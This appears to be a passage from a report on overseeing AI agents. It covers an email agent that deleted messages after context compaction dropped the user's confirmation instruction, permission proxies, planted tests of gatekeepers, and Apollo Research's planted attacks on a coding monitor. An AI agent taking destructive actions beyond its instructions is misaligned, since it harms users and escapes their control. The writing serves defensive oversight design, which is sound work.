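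The agent had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost the original instruction in the real inbox. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* adds that this happened during "compaction" of a large inbox. Compaction condenses an agent's earlier conversation to make room for new material. If the condensed version leaves out an instruction, the agent carries on as though nobody had given it.

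Yue had in effect asked for a confirmation prompt, but nothing outside the agent enforced it. Her trial missed this weakness, probably because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Trials of agents in shared spaces could miss it too if they use a quiet channel or a short meeting. This is one user's account of one failure, so it can't show how often agents lose such instructions.

The simplest protection would have been to give the agent access that let it read emails but not delete them. The email service would then have refused every deletion, whatever the agent remembered. Where an agent sometimes needs to delete things, a separate program can stand between the agent and the service:

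1. The agent sends its request to the program, which holds the only working credentials for the service.
2. The program compares the request with the user's rules.
3. It forwards the request, blocks it or holds it until the user answers.

Yan's prototype asks the user instead of going ahead when it has no rule for a request or is unsure what a tool does. In the simulation with "never" rules, sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of other tools interrupted unnecessarily from 4% to 7%. Most of the remaining errors were cases in which the prototype was confident but wrong.

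A meeting platform controls the connection, so an agent in the lobby can't enter without approval, even if its software fails to wait. Control is weaker after admission. A host's chat request to stop recording works only if the notetaker's software complies, but ejecting the notetaker makes the platform stop sending it audio. An effective stop control therefore has to work even when the agent doesn't cooperate.

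### Planted tests

An organisation has to measure its gatekeepers' decisions to know whether any of these designs has improved them. Airports do this with threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray images of passengers' bags that a security officer is examining. If the officer reports it, a message explains that it was a test. If not, the software records a miss and tells the officer. This gives the airport an estimate of how often officers catch threats, and it gives officers practice at recognising things they might otherwise never see.

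A meeting platform could do the same by placing a fake notetaker in the lobby. If the host admitted it, nothing would join the call, and the platform would explain what should have made the host suspicious.

The precision of the result depends on the number of tests. If gatekeepers refuse a share p of n planted requests, a standard 95% interval for the true catch rate, known as the Wilson interval, is:

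**[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96**

If gatekeepers refuse 14 of 100 planted requests, the estimated catch rate is 14%, with an interval from about 9% to 22%. The other rows show the same catch rate with fewer or more tests.

| Planted requests | Refused | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 7% to 26% |
| 100 | 14 | 9% to 22% |
| 1,000 | 140 | 12% to 16% |

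A hundred tests would be enough to show that these gatekeepers miss most bad requests, but might not be enough to show that a new design helps. If gatekeepers refused 25 of another 100 bad requests after a redesign, the estimated improvement would be 11 percentage points, but the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 22 points.

A host who receives two real requests per working day, and one planted test request for every 20 real ones, would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to complete 100 tests. Fifty such hosts together would complete 100 tests in 20 working days. The result would describe only the group, because two tests per host are far too few to judge anyone individually.

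Frequent tests with planted bad requests can make reviewers more alert. This distorts a one-off measurement of their performance, but it is a benefit if the tests continue permanently. If one request in 1,000 is bad, adding ten planted ones makes bad requests about 11 times as common.

Planted tests also have drawbacks. Hosts who fear failing may refuse everything unfamiliar, so an organisation also needs to track how often they wrongly refuse agents. Hosts might also learn to recognise the tests. A test can only measure how well hosts catch the kinds of agent its designer thought of.

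Keeping the test cases secret from whoever designs the check reduces the last problem. Apollo Research, a safety company, planted artificial attacks in records of coding work for Anthropic, which then strengthened auto mode against those that succeeded. Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the old version would have missed and missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught, so the improvement carried over to new attacks. An organisation could also use unseen tests to check whether training has taught its hosts to judge agents or only to recognise earlier tests.

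### Rotation and audits of approval runs

Yu and colleagues propose, but did not test, two further measures for people who review code written by agents. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many agents' pull requests, and have a second person inspect the work of any reviewer with a long run of approvals.

Rotating reviewers has some indirect support. In one study, approval rose with a reviewer's own experience of agents' code, and in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, people caught more risky apps after a break. But a replacement may know less about the project or the people involved. For example, a new moderator might read every request to add an agent and still not know that the group rejected the same agent last spring.

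A long run of approvals is informative only where approval is not the usual answer. A code reviewer who normally approves 40% of pull requests would approve ten in a row about once in 10,000 attempts (0.4^10), if each decision were independent. That run is worth checking, although a batch of similar, simple changes could explain it. A programmer who normally approves 97% of permission prompts has about a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row (0.97^50), even if they read every one. An audit that flagged every such run would mostly find people doing nothing wrong, and the auditor would soon develop alert fatigue as well.

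A second inspection is more useful if it compares approvals with their outcomes. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their own approval rate next to the defects later found in the code they approved. Meeting hosts would need equivalent information, such as whether a notetaker they admitted kept its transcript longer than the organisation allows.
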